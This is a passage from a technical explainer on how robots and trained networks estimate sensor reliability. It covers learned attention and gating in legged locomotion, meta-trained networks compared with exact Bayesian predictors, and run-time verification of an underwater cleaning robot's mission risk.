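Proprioception has reliability problems too. A robot can work out how far it has moved from the angles of its legs, but only using feet that are still on the ground, not swinging or slipping. Engineers usually handle this with a contact detector and a hand-tuned threshold. In *TRACE*, Kong, Kim and Hwangbo (2026) trained a network to estimate the motion of a four-legged robot without one.

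TRACE uses attention, a mechanism that spreads a total weight of 1 over several inputs. There are six: the accelerometer, the gyroscope and the four legs. For each input $i$, the network computes a score from the robot's recent motion, represented by a vector $Q$, and a vector $k_i$ that describes the input. The weights are

$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}, \qquad s_i = \frac{Q \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}}$$

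where $d$ is the length of the vectors. The network does this twice in parallel, and Kong and colleagues average the two sets of weights for their analysis.

The researchers compared the weights with the true contact states in two million simulated samples, each of one foot at one moment. The weights averaged 0.211 for feet on the ground and 0.006 for swinging feet, and distinguished the two with an AUC (another name for AUROC) of 0.96. The foot with the highest weight was on the ground in 96% of cases, compared with 56% for feet in general. Among feet on the ground, the weight fell as the point of contact moved faster, which happens when a foot slips.

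The network had help learning to detect contact, although nobody set a contact threshold. Kong and colleagues added a training penalty equal to each foot's speed at the point of contact, multiplied by that foot's share of the attention. Moving attention from a fast foot to a stationary one therefore reduced the penalty. The calculation used the direction of the ground surface, which the simulator supplied. Without the penalty, the average weight on swinging feet was 0.045, which is still low but more than seven times the average with it.

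On a real robot, TRACE also did well on a soft air mat, which the simulated training had not included. Over a 29-metre course, its position error was 0.15 metres, 54% lower than the best alternative's. The attention weights were compared with true contact only in simulation, so it's not clear how well they tracked reliable footing on the mat.

### Weights and probabilities

Kong and colleagues call the attention a soft measure of reliability. Miki and colleagues write that their belief estimator learned during training to assess how reliable the terrain data were. Both descriptions fit the behaviour, but neither weight is the probability that a reading is correct.

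The weight a system gives a reading depends on more than the sensor's accuracy. In the lander's filter, the rangefinder reading that got a weight of 0.36 would have got 0.93 if the standard deviation of the altitude estimate had been 300 metres instead of 60, even though the rangefinder was no more accurate. The terrain gate could likewise close because the map is bad, because the memory already contains the same information, or because the ground is flat and the details don't matter. In TRACE, the joint sensors of a swinging leg may be working perfectly even though their readings provide little information about how the body is moving.

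Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they ask whether brain activity represents uncertainty or merely accompanies it. Walker, Pohl and colleagues (2022), in *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty*, apply four criteria. Roughly, the activity should change with the uncertainty (sensitivity), not just reflect something else (specificity), mean the same thing whatever caused the uncertainty (invariance), and affect what happens next (functionality). *Source Invariance and Probabilistic Transfer* (2024) proposes testing invariance directly by varying the source of uncertainty and checking whether the response depends only on the level of uncertainty.

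The terrain gate meets the last criterion, functionality, because it multiplies the terrain features and removing it changes the robot's commands. The evidence that it meets the other criteria is weak. Miki and colleagues infer only indirectly that the gate closes when the map is bad, because the gated and ungated students perform alike in that case. TRACE's attention clearly passes the sensitivity test, at least in simulation. A good experiment on the terrain gate would be to produce equally large map errors by imitating snow, drift and missing data, and compare the gate values. Another would be to keep the map error fixed and change only how much the terrain matters. If the gate value then changed, the gate would be measuring usefulness.

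The controller may need only a useful estimate to walk, but the lack of a probability matters more when the robot should stop or look again. Miki and colleagues give the example of a cliff whose far side the sensors can't see. The controller fills the gap with continuous ground, so the robot might step off. Averaging doesn't help here, just as it didn't help the lander. If the ground continues level with probability 90% and drops by 2 metres with probability 10%, the guess that minimizes the squared error is a drop of 20 centimetres, an easy step for ANYmal. Miki and colleagues suggest that a robot with an explicit estimate of its uncertainty could first feel for the ground with a foot.

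Later designs partly achieve this. *GAIT* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a related network that, according to Kong and colleagues, predicts both the robot's velocity and the uncertainty of that prediction, for use in a Kalman filter. In *PROOF*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a gate directly to detect whether they had corrupted the camera image. Its score is closer to a reliability estimate, but it still depends on the share of corrupted images in training, which was roughly a third on ordinary terrain. If only one image in a hundred is bad on a real mission, a score that meant a 50% chance of corruption during training should mean about a 2% chance on the mission.

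### Faults that the training left out

A network trained this way learns only from the faults its designers simulated. Wang and colleagues also tested their gate on faults left out of training. It missed 3.1% of corrupted images when the corruption was of a kind used in training, such as a blocked camera or random noise, and 24% when it was one of two new kinds, stripes and patches resembling reflections. The AUROC fell only from 0.999 to 0.995, so the gate still ranked bad images below good ones, but many of the new bad images scored above the fixed cut-off. A higher cut-off would have caught more of them, though nobody could have known where to set it without examples of the new faults.

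On a real four-legged robot, Wang and colleagues' controller handled most disturbances, including a covered camera, a flashlight and a waving mirror. It did worst on stairs with artificial motion blur, succeeding in three of five trials at 0.5 metres per second and two of five at 1 metre per second. A blurred image may be harder to reject than a blocked one because it still looks like terrain.

*CAP* (2026) trains a network to repair bad depth images instead of ignoring them. With the camera partly covered, a two-legged robot succeeded in 19 of 20 trials. With it fully covered, the robot climbed stairs in all five attempts but failed all 15 trials on courses with platforms or gaps. No weighting of the inputs could have supplied the missing view of a gap. With an explicit reliability estimate, the robot could at least have stopped, but *CAP* leaves that to future work.

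A controller can respond badly to accurate terrain data when it faces a hazard that was missing from its training. In *Learning Perceptive Bipedal Locomotion over Irregular Terrain*, van Marum, Sabatelli and Kasaei (2023) used Miki and colleagues' belief encoder on a simulated two-legged robot. The resulting controller beat a blind one on steps and stairs but did worse at a trench half a metre deep, because the robot tried to step into it. The researchers suspect this was because the training terrain contained no dangerous areas. An estimate of sensor reliability would not have helped, since the main problem was how the controller used the data.

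The fault can also be in an input that the gate doesn't cover. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, trained a second network to make ANYmal fall while the robot was using Miki and colleagues' controller. The attacking network could add errors of up to 3 degrees to the robot's estimate of its orientation and change the commanded velocity within normal limits. The attack toppled the simulated robot on flat ground and made the real one lose its balance. It failed when the errors were limited to 2 degrees.

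The orientation estimate is part of proprioception, which the controller relies on when the map is bad. Shi and colleagues found that normal errors in this estimate reached almost 3 degrees when the real robot walked indoors. An attack uses the worst possible sequence of errors, so the result doesn't show how often such a fall would happen by chance. After they retrained the controller with attacks in 5% of the simulated runs, newly trained attackers could not make the robot fall, even with errors of up to 5 degrees.

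## Trained networks compared with the exact Bayesian answer

The walking robot's network learned to discount bad maps without storing a probability that a map is bad. There is reason to expect this from networks with memory that train on many varied episodes. In small problems, researchers can calculate the exact Bayesian answer and measure how close the network comes to it.

### Why training favours the posterior

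Suppose a robot gets a new detector in every training episode, and the detector's accuracy is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After each reading, an independent check shows whether the reading was right. The network receives these results one at a time and forecasts whether the next reading will be right. Each forecast is scored by its log loss, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the actual outcome. A 75% forecast that the reading will be right has a loss of 0.42 bits if it is right and 2 bits if it is wrong.

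Out of 1,200 episodes, about 400 begin with two right readings, and in about 300 of those the third reading is also right. The network receives the same input in all 400, so it must give the same forecast each time. The average log loss is 0.81 bits for a forecast of 75%, 1 bit for 50% and 0.94 bits for 90%. A forecast of 100%, the raw frequency so far, has an infinite loss because the third reading is wrong in about 100 of the episodes. The best forecast, 75%, is also the mean of Beta(3, 1), the posterior after two right readings. Accurate detectors are more likely than poor ones to start with two right readings, so grouping the episodes by how they start has the same effect as applying Bayes' rule.

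The same holds for any history. If the posterior prediction is $p$ and the network forecasts $q$, its average loss is

$$L(q) = L(p) + p\log_2\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

The last two terms together are the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when $q = p$ and positive otherwise. For $p = 0.75$ and $q = 0.9$, it is 0.13 bits. Training that reduces the average loss therefore moves the forecasts towards the posterior prediction, even though the network receives neither the detectors' accuracies nor Bayes' rule.

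The mix of training episodes acts as the prior. If half of the training detectors were right 80% of the time and the other half 20%, then after ten right readings in a row, the best forecast of the chance that the next reading is right would be 80%. If accuracies were instead spread evenly from 0% to 100%, it would be 92%.

This argument holds only for a fully trained network on episodes from the training distribution. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) lists the ideal conditions as sufficient capacity, infinite data and perfect optimization, and notes that these are not met in practice. The network also needs enough memory to hold the record of right and wrong readings.

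Even a perfect network can't extract more information from its inputs than Bayes' rule can. If it received only Roxanne's gauge readings and no dipstick readings, its best forecast would still be the prior.

### The founding experiment

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested whether trained networks behave as the theory predicts on 14 tasks with known optimal solutions. Ten were prediction tasks, including the detector problem above, posed as a biased coin. The other four were two-armed bandits, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two levers with unknown payoffs. Each episode lasted 20 steps and had freshly drawn parameters. The researchers trained ten LSTMs, a common kind of recurrent network, for each task.

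On the prediction tasks, the network and the exact Bayesian predictor received the same observations, and the difference between their forecasts was measured by summing the KL divergences over the 20 steps. On the bandit tasks, their rewards were compared instead, because several strategies can be equally good. The trained networks were almost indistinguishable from the Bayesian agents on both measures. All ten training runs converged on similar behaviour, and in illustrative runs the networks continued to work for 30 steps.

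Networks without an LSTM's memory, which received only a window of recent observations, did much worse than the LSTM when the window was short. With a window as long as the episode, they nearly matched the LSTM on some tasks, but on others their performance levelled off below the LSTM's.

Two systems can compute the same forecasts in different ways, so Mikulik and colleagues also compared internal states. They treated each system as a state machine, which has one rule for moving to the next state and another for producing an output. For the coin, the Bayesian machine's state is two counts, and the LSTM's is 64 numbers. Machine A simulates machine B if a fixed translation turns every state of B into a state of A, and the translated states evolve and produce outputs in the same way as the originals.

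The researchers trained a small network to translate one machine's states into the other's and measured two errors. The state dissimilarity is the mean squared error between the translated states and the real ones. The output dissimilarity is the difference in output when the translated state replaces the second machine's real state. They measured both errors in both directions.

The Bayesian machine simulated the trained networks very well, but the networks did not always simulate the Bayesian machine accurately. Mikulik and colleagues think this is because the networks kept unnecessary detail, which training does not penalize. For example, the sequences right-wrong-right and wrong-right-right lead to the same two counts but can leave an LSTM in two different states. A translation that assigns one LSTM state to each pair of counts cannot reproduce both.

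They also found that state dissimilarity was often about as low for untrained networks as for trained ones, the same problem that *Markovian Circuit Tracing* had with its probes. The output test is therefore more informative.

### Optimal actions with untidy beliefs

*Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to tasks in which the agent has to gather information or the hidden state changes. In one of them, the Tiger problem, a tiger is behind one of two doors and a treasure is behind the other. The agent loses 100 points if it opens the tiger's door and earns 10 if it opens the treasure's. It can also give up 1 point to listen for the tiger, which identifies the tiger's door correctly 70% or 80% of the time, depending on the version.

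The Bayesian belief state is the probability that the tiger is on the left. Opening a door has a positive expected payoff only if the agent is more than 10/11, or about 91%, sure that the treasure is behind it. Two matching reports from a sensor that is right 80% of the time make the agent 94% sure. With a 70% sensor, two matching reports make it only 84% sure, and a third raises that to 93%. In a harder version, the tiger also changes sides with probability 0.1 at each step, so reports become less informative as they age.

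Kuo and colleagues trained two kinds of agent. In both, a recurrent network fed into a bottleneck, a narrow layer of 4 to 16 numbers that the agent used to choose its actions. The first kind learned everything from reward. In the second, the recurrent network and bottleneck were trained only to predict the next observation and reward, and a separate network learned to choose actions based on the bottleneck. The researchers call this second approach predictive coding, after a theory of how the brain works.

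The table gives the state dissimilarity for translating Bayesian belief states into each agent's bottleneck, multiplied by 100. Lower values mean a closer match.

| Task | Reward only | With prediction training | Near-optimal return from reward alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-armed bandit | 5.38 | 0.81 | Yes |
| Tiger, 80% sensor | 8.04 | 2.92 | Yes |
| Moving tiger, 80% sensor | 6.27 | 1.78 | Yes |
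| Moving tiger, 70% sensor | 7.1 | 2.3 | No |
| Oracle bandit | 51.29 | 2.33 | No |

In the first three tasks, the reward-trained agents acted almost optimally, although their internal states were further from the Bayesian ones. One likely reason is that choosing an action takes less information than making a prediction. The best action is to listen whether the agent is 60% or 70% sure that the tiger is on the left. But the chance that the next report is "left" differs between the two cases, so prediction training rewards distinguishing them.

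In the oracle bandit, one of ten levers pays 5 and the others pay 1. An eleventh lever pays less than 1 on average, but the size of its payment identifies the best lever. The agent has six pulls, so it should pull the eleventh lever once and then the best one five times. The reward-trained agents learned to pull the eleventh lever first but did not consistently use what it revealed. The agents with prediction training learned the whole strategy.

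The improvement was confined to the bottleneck. On the two-armed bandit, the dissimilarity for the recurrent layer was higher with prediction training (21.37) than without it (11.43). Reading a belief out of such an agent therefore depends on choosing the right layer. Prediction training also took 30–40% longer.

Kuo and colleagues then gave an 80% sensor to agents trained on the moving tiger with a 70% sensor. Agents with prediction training scored −15.9 on average, close to the optimum, and the others scored −25.6. This suggests that the better belief states transfer to a sensor with a different reliability. The evidence is limited, because if these scores discount later rewards by 5% per step, as in the study's training objective, an agent that listened for 30 steps and never opened a door would score about −15.7.

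### Small transformers and exact posteriors

Feder and Urbanke (2026) made the same comparison with transformers in *Learning Source Structure*. They trained one small transformer on coins with a bias of 20% or 80%, and another on coins with any bias from 0 to 1, which are the two detector mixes described earlier. They then tested both on coins with a bias of 20% or 80%. Over 256 predictions, the total loss of the transformer trained on such coins was 2.293 bits lower than the other's. The difference between exact Bayesian predictors with the two corresponding priors was almost the same, at 2.290 bits.

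*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) tested a transformer on a problem like the robot in the ring of 16 locations, with a noisy sensor and a hidden state that moves among five values. Each sequence began with a list of new movement and sensor probabilities. The researchers compared the entropy of the transformer's forecasts, which measures in bits how spread out they are, with the exact Bayesian value. The average error was 0.000075 bits on sequences of 20 steps, the training length, and 0.029 bits at 50 steps, which is still small but nearly 400 times as large.

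Accuracy depended on the type of network. In a separate comparison on this problem, a transformer had an error of 0.049 bits. An LSTM had an error of 0.411 bits, about the same as a network with no recurrence or attention. Kuo and colleagues' recurrent networks had worked with a moving tiger, but its rate of movement was the same in every episode, whereas Agarwal and colleagues' networks had to apply new rates each time.

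Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026), in *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, trained a transformer to identify which of two kinds of rule had produced pairs of numbers from 0 to 15. The rule either added a fixed amount, wrapping round at 16, or matched inputs to outputs arbitrarily. If both kinds are equally likely at first, three pairs that fit the addition rule raise its probability to 99.5%. With ordinary numbers, the transformer's entropy error was 0.12 bits. When the researchers renamed the numbers at random in every sequence and listed the new order at the start, the error was 1.28 bits, and a model 112 times as large also failed. Renaming makes no difference to an exact Bayesian calculation, so the fault lay in the procedure the network had learned. The network had no such trouble with rules that needed no arithmetic, such as swapping numbers in pairs.

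Matching forecasts also don't determine the network's full posterior. A forecast of 50% for the next reading fits both a detector of completely unknown accuracy and one known to be right half the time. As in the corridor example, the difference matters for a mission that needs ten right readings in a row, because the chance of getting them is 1 in 11 with the first detector and about 1 in 1,000 with the second.

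Aswadi and colleagues have the network continue a sequence many times, feeding its own sampled predictions back in, and record the frequency of ones in each completed sequence. The distribution of those frequencies approximates the posterior. For a transformer trained on coins of every bias and given 5 ones and 27 zeros, this distribution closely followed the exact answer, Beta(6, 28). A planner could estimate the chance of mission success in the same way, by counting how many continuations contain the readings required for success.

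### What a correct posterior leaves open

Wu (2026) argues in *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* that correct posterior predictions show less about a system than they seem to. The paper is mainly about David Hume's account of how people come to judge that one thing causes another, but it includes some simple constructions that apply to any estimator.

In one of them, two systems must work out from an example whether to flip a binary input. Both store the same probability that flipping is required and report it correctly when asked. The first system uses that probability to decide whether to flip, while the second always returns the input unchanged. Comparing their posteriors could not tell them apart. Two robots could likewise report a 99% probability that a detector is wired backwards, but only one might reverse the detector's readings. The language model that walked in directions it had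 correctly reported as blocked had a similar fault.

Agarwal and colleagues' transformer received the sensor probabilities at the start of each sequence, so its success showed that it could use a sensor model, not that it could estimate one from examples. The coin experiments come closer to testing whether a network can estimate reliability, but they supply the outcome of every toss, which for a sensor would require an independent check on every reading.

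Wu also distinguishes calculating with a claim from believing it, because a scientist can make correct predictions from a model she thinks is false. An engineer can test which of the two a system is doing by changing the stored probability and checking whether the system acts differently.

### Explicit and learned estimators compared

Unlike an explicit estimator, whose assumptions an engineer writes down, a trained network gets its assumptions from its training episodes, and some may be accidental. If a simulator contains only 20 detectors, the forecast with the lowest training loss treats those 20 as the only ones possible. Aswadi and colleagues reproduced an earlier finding that networks trained on few distinct tasks behave roughly this way. With more tasks, the networks behave as if any task from the wider distribution were possible, even though the narrower assumption would still give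 a lower training loss. With an intermediate number of tasks, they first generalize and then specialize as training continues, so the effective prior can depend on when training stops.

Whether exact calculation or a trained network takes less computation depends on the problem. Updating a beta distribution takes one addition per reading, whereas Mikulik and colleagues trained each prediction network for 10 million steps to get nearly the same forecasts. But exact calculation becomes impractical when the unknowns interact. If 20 sensors can each have one of 10 accuracies and their faults may be linked in any way, a full table needs 10²⁰ probabilities. A network does most of its computation during training and then a fixed or slowly growing amount per reading, which makes it attractive when someone can simulate the problem but not solve it exactly.

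The explicit estimator is easier to inspect than a trained network because its two counts mean the same thing in every episode. Interpreting a network's state requires a translator or many sampled continuations. The researchers could check these methods only because they already had the exact answer, which would not be available for a problem too complex to calculate exactly.

Trained networks and exact Bayesian predictors can fail in the same way when conditions differ from those assumed. Feder and Urbanke trained a transformer on streams of symbols that each encoded two independent quantities, then scrambled the code. Their theory predicted that an exact Bayesian predictor with the old assumptions would lose 2.237 bits per symbol more than one built for the new source, however long the stream. After 1,024 symbols, the extra loss was 2.299 bits per symbol for the Bayesian predictor and 2.309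 for the transformer.

They also changed the source partway through a stream. Neither predictor adjusted for the change, and their estimates recovered only as new data outweighed the old. For a detector that is right 90 times in its first 100 readings and then does no better than chance, the beta estimate would still be about 83% after 20 more readings, and a network trained only on constant detectors should give about the same figure. Training a network doesn't remove the problem of a wrong assumption about drift, which also caused errors in the swarm's filter when its sensors stopped decaying.

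But a network can also fail in ways that an engineer can't predict from its training distribution, as the longer sequences and renamed numbers showed. If she knows that an explicit estimator's model is wrong, she can usually calculate how wrong its answers will be, but she has to test a network to find out.

Exact Bayesian inference and trained networks both have trouble with a fault that nobody foresaw. Bayes' rule only moves probability among the listed possibilities and, as Wu points out, can't add a new one. A network has no such list, but it wasn't trained on the fault either, so its response is arbitrary. Improbable readings can be a sign of such a fault. If a detector has been right 95% of the time and is then wrong five times in a row, the probability of that run was about 3 in 10 million. Rescaling the posteriors to sum to 1 discards this information, so a designer has to monitor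 the probability of the readings separately. The same monitoring works on a network's forecasts.

Such a monitor misses other faults. Suppose a detector starts to alternate between right and wrong readings. The beta estimate drifts towards 50% and the average loss becomes about 1 bit per reading, which is normal for a sensor that is right half the time, even though every reading is now predictable. The pattern is missing from the two counts because they don't record the order of the readings. An LSTM's untidy state might still contain that order, and engineers could then perhaps use it by retraining only the output layer. None of these experiments tested this, and a compact bottleneck of the kind Kuo and colleagues produced might well have discarded the order too.

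The explicit estimator is easier to repair than the network once someone has identified the fault. If the robot has logged its readings, an engineer can add "alternating" to the list of possibilities, give it a prior and rerun the calculation. Repairing the network means simulating the fault and training again, which took Kuo and colleagues 10 to 48 hours per model even for these small problems.

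## An underwater robot that recalculates its chance of completing a mission

An explicit estimator can calculate the chance that a whole mission will succeed if engineers can list the mission's stages and the events that end each one. Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues did this in *Bayesian learning for the robust verification of autonomous robots* (2024) for a simulated underwater robot that inspects the chains anchoring floating wind turbines to the seabed. If marine growth hides a chain, the robot can clean it with a high-pressure water jet. A cleaning attempt may fail, and it has a very small chance of seriously damaging the chain or the robot.

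The robot repeats the calculation before every cleaning attempt. Engineers call this run-time verification because the robot checks during the mission whether a plan still meets its requirements. The result is a range of probabilities because nobody knows exactly how often attempts fail or cause damage.

### From event rates to a chance of success

The framework uses a continuous-time Markov model, which consists of states and the rates of the events that move the robot between them. The states include inspecting a chain, cleaning it and travelling to the next one. An event's rate is the average number of times it happens per hour spent in the state. The model assumes constant rates, so how long the robot has already been cleaning does not affect what happens next.

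If an event has rate $\lambda$, the probability that it doesn't happen within $t$ hours is $e^{-\lambda t}$. A robot with a failure rate of 0.001 per hour therefore has a 0.990 probability of surviving a ten-hour mission. At 0.01 per hour, the probability is 0.905. If an engineer knows only that the rate is between these two values, the survival probability could be anywhere from 0.905 to 0.990.

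When several events could end a state, their rates add up. The average time in the state is 1 divided by the total rate, and the probability that a given event comes first is its rate divided by the total. If cleaning succeeds at a rate of 1.5 per hour, fails at 0.5 per hour and causes damage at 0.01 per hour, an attempt lasts about half an hour on average and has a 74.6% chance of success, a 24.9% chance of failure and a 0.5% chance of damage.

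If the robot retries after every failure, the probability that it causes damage before the chain is clean is

$$P(\text{damage}) = \frac{r_{\text{damage}}}{r_{\text{clean}} + r_{\text{damage}}} = \frac{0.01}{1.51} \approx 0.66\%$$

The failure rate drops out of the calculation because a failed attempt only leads to another attempt, but failures still take time and energy. If the robot needs 15 minutes to prepare each retry, a chain takes about 45 minutes on average. If six chains all need cleaning, the chance of damage is 3.9%.

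Now suppose that the damage rate could be anywhere from 0.005 to 0.02 per hour. The chance of damage over six chains then ranges from 2.0% to 7.6%. If the robot must keep this chance below 5% even at the highest damage rate, it can plan to clean only three chains, because the risk at that rate is 3.9% for three chains and 5.2% for four.

### Events the robot sees often

The robot will probably see several failed attempts, so it can estimate their rate from a count. The standard Bayesian method treats earlier knowledge as if it were $t_0$ hours of observation at an average rate of $\lambda_0$. After $n$ failures in $t$ hours of cleaning, the estimated rate is

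$$\lambda = \frac{t_0\lambda_0 + n}{t_0 + t}$$

This works like the beta distribution for the corridor detector, which also added imaginary observations to the real ones. Choosing $\lambda_0$ and $t_0$ is difficult because experts may disagree about both, so Zhao and colleagues let the engineer give a range for each. These ranges define a set of priors, and the estimator outputs the lowest and highest values of $\lambda$ that any prior in the set produces.

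Suppose the experts put the failure rate between 0.1 and 0.3 per hour and think their opinion is worth 10 to 20 hours of data. If the robot then sees 6 failures in 30 hours, the estimate runs from 0.16 to 0.24. After 60 failures in 300 hours, it runs from 0.194 to 0.206.

The range can miss the true rate if the experts were wrong. For example, if the robot's true rate is 0.6 failures per hour and it records 180 failures in 300 hours, the range is 0.569 to 0.590. More data will bring the range closer to 0.6, but Zhao and colleagues found in their tests that a strong but wrong prior slows this. If the true rate varies over time, they suggest adding a method that detects sudden changes.

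The range is also too narrow to be read as a range for the failure rate itself. Each prior gives a distribution of possible rates, and the estimator keeps only the mean. After 6 failures in 30 hours, the means run from 0.16 to 0.24, but a true rate of 0.1 or 0.3 would still be quite plausible.

### Events the robot has not seen

The chance of catastrophic damage is harder to estimate because the robot has normally never caused any, so the observed frequency is zero. An estimate based on a complete prior would depend heavily on the prior's exact shape, which nobody can justify.

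Zhao and colleagues' second estimator needs only partial prior knowledge, such as "the damage rate is below 0.001 per hour with probability 90%". Infinitely many priors fit this description. At a damage rate of $\lambda$, the probability of no damage in $t$ hours is $e^{-\lambda t}$. The estimator uses this likelihood in Bayes' rule to find the lowest and highest posterior means that these priors can produce.

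In this example, the lower end is always zero because one permitted prior puts 90% of its probability on a rate of zero and the other 10% on rates so high that the robot would already have caused damage. The upper end comes from a prior that puts 90% on exactly 0.001 and 10% on a rate of roughly $1/t$, which is high enough to raise the mean but low enough that $t$ hours without damage would not be surprising. The upper end is about 0.0049 per hour after 10 hours, 0.0014 after 100 and 0.00104 after 1,000. It never falls below 0.001, however long the robot works without damage, because the engineer's statement allows a rate of 0.001.

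High damage rates, though unlikely, can therefore determine the upper end of the estimated range early in a mission. In the published simulation, the prior gave a probability of at least 98% to damage rates below a threshold of one or two in ten million per unit of time. The remaining 1% to 2% covered higher rates, with no maximum. After one unit of time without damage, the upper end of the range works out at about 0.004 to 0.007, tens of thousands of times the threshold. Engineers could lower it by stating a maximum rate, but they would need evidence for that maximum.

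Zhao and colleagues prove only that the range contains the posterior means, although they describe it as containing the true rate. A robot with a true damage rate of 0.005 per hour has a 61% chance of completing its first 100 hours undamaged. If it does, the estimator in the example above would report a range of 0 to 0.0014, which excludes the true rate.

### The cleaning mission

The simulated robot had six chains to inspect. At each chain that needed cleaning, it considered plans that specified which of the remaining chains to clean. A plan was acceptable if its probability of catastrophic damage was at most 5% and its expected energy use did not exceed the energy left. The robot chose the acceptable plan that cleaned the most chains, breaking ties at random.

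Engineers built the model before the mission and fixed the rates for inspection, travel and preparing a retry. The robot estimated the rates of failure, damage and successful cleaning as it worked. It treated success as an event it had not yet observed, because it successfully cleans each chain only once. A program called a model checker then calculated ranges for each plan's damage probability and energy use.

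At the third chain, four chains remained, so eight plans included cleaning the current one. All eight were acceptable, and the robot chose to clean all four chains. Its first attempt to clean the third chain failed and used up energy, which ruled out that plan. Three of the seven remaining plans involved cleaning three chains, and the robot picked one of them at random. The second attempt also failed. Five plans were still acceptable, but only one involved cleaning three chains, so the robot switched to it. The third attempt succeeded. By the time the robot was cleaning the last chain, it had cleaned three others, skipped one and found one that needed no cleaning.

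In another example, Zhao and colleagues followed several plans through repeated failures at one chain and found that the probability ranges widened after each failure. One plan's worst-case probability of avoiding catastrophic damage stayed above the required 95% for the first three attempts but fell below it before the fourth. No acceptable plan remained, so the robot skipped the chain.

More data made the ranges wider because time spent cleaning without success lowers the estimated success rate faster than time without damage lowers the estimated damage rate. Suppose the highest plausible damage rate falls from 0.02 to 0.015 per hour, while the lowest plausible success rate falls from 1 to 0.2. By the formula for repeated attempts, the worst-case chance of damage at that chain rises from 2% to 7%. The increase is sensible because a chain that has resisted three attempts will probably expose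 the robot to many more hours of risk.

Zhao and colleagues also timed the calculation in ten runs. Almost all the time went to the model checker rather than to the estimators or choosing a plan. Six chains allow 64 combinations of cleaning and skipping, and the number halves with each chain the robot passes, so the first decision took longest. Times varied little between runs, and the researchers judged them reasonable for this mission, but 20 chains would allow more than a million combinations.

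The 5% limit on "mission failure" doesn't count skipped chains or running out of energy as failures. A robot that skipped every chain would therefore meet it easily. Energy is covered by a separate rule, which restricts only the expected amount used. If a plan's expected energy use exactly equals the energy left, the robot could run out perhaps a third to a half of the time. Recalculating before each attempt reduces this danger, but limiting the probability of running out would address it directly.

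The experiments show how the robot changes its plan, but they don't test whether its forecasts are calibrated. Checking a damage rate of one in ten million would take far more missions than anyone could run. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) describes an earlier version of the framework, which used data from a real underwater deployment, with valve turning as its example.

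### Missing events and linked failures

The robot can learn the rates during the mission but not the structure of the model. Suppose the engineers forgot that the robot could become tangled in a fishing net, which happens at a rate of 0.01 per hour. In the earlier ten-hour example, the reported survival probability would still be 0.905 to 0.990, entirely above the correct range of 0.819 to 0.896. Schiaparelli's simulations similarly left out the violent swinging under the parachute.

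The model also treats failed attempts and damage as separate events with their own rates, although a strong current could make both more likely. In that case, several failed attempts should raise the estimated damage rate, but the estimator lowers it because the robot has spent more time cleaning without causing damage. The simulated mission did use one failure rate for all six chains because they were close together, so a failure at one chain affected the forecast for the others. Engineers could add "strong current" as a state with its own rates if they thought of it in advance.

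Another approach, the phased-mission fault tree, tracks how one component failure affects several stages of a mission. A fault tree is a diagram of the combinations of component failures that would make a stage fail. The University of Nottingham's *Decision Making for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* applies the method to a drone that takes off, climbs, flies to a search area, scans it, descends and lands. After a failure, a completed stage or a change in the weather, the software recalculates the chances of missing the objective and of a catastrophe. The drone continues if these chances are acceptable and otherwise changes its plan. To save time in flight, engineers do what work they can beforehand, and the drone does the rest during the mission.

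Multiplying the success probabilities of the phases can give the wrong answer, because a part that fails in one phase may still be broken in the next. Suppose a drone needs at least one of its two generators, and each working generator has a 10% chance of failing in each of two phases. Each generator has a 19% chance of failing by the end of the mission, so the chance of losing both is 3.6%. Treating both generators as new at the start of each phase would give a 1% chance of losing both in the same phase, or 2.0% over the mission. The 3.6% figure assumes that the generators fail independently, but contaminated fuel could stop both at once.

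### Records that come from the robot's own sensors

Zhao and colleagues assume that the robot always knows its true state, including whether a chain is clean. A real robot would have to judge that with its camera, often in murky water. Suppose 40 of 100 attempts leave growth on the chain, but the camera misses it in half of those cases. The robot then records 20 failures instead of 40. More attempts will narrow its estimated range around the wrong failure rate, as happened when Roxanne counted her fuel gauge's readings as correct.

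Missed damage has a similar effect. If the robot detects only one in ten damaging events, 100 hours without recorded damage count as only 10 hours of evidence. In the earlier example, the upper end of the estimated damage rate would rise from 0.0014 to 0.0049 per hour.

A hidden Markov model can allow for such errors because it assumes that the system has only evidence about the true state. Zhao and colleagues suggest combining their estimators with these models, but as far as they know, the existing tools for verifying such models work only in discrete time steps.

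### Mission failure caused by wrong state estimates

*Safety Verification of Fault Tolerant Goal-based Control Programs with Estimation Uncertainty* (Braman and Murray, 2008) does allow for wrong state estimates, in discrete steps, and gives the clearest formal link between sensor reliability and mission success. Its method starts with a control program that engineers have already proved safe, assuming its state estimates are always right. Any remaining route to an unsafe condition must therefore involve a wrong estimate, and the method adds up the probabilities of those routes.

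Braman and Murray pair each actual state with an estimated one. The estimated state determines what the robot does, and the actual state determines whether that action is safe. In their simplest example, one uncertain quantity, such as a sensor's health, is either GOOD or POOR. There are four pairs, written with the actual state first:

| Actual, estimated | Result |
|---|---|
| GOOD, GOOD | The task continues |
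| POOR, POOR | The robot stops safely |
| GOOD, POOR | Unsafe |
| POOR, GOOD | Unsafe |

For a task that takes $c$ steps, with $c$ at least 2, the probability of becoming unsafe is

$$P(\text{unsafe}) = a + W\left(\sum_{i=0}^{c-2} Q^i\right)u$$

Here $a$ is the probability of starting in an unsafe pair, and $W$ is the probability of starting in a pair that lets the task continue. $Q$ is the probability of moving from one such pair to another at the next step, and $u$ is the probability of moving from such a pair to an unsafe one. With several continuing pairs, $W$ and $u$ become lists of probabilities and $Q$ becomes a table.

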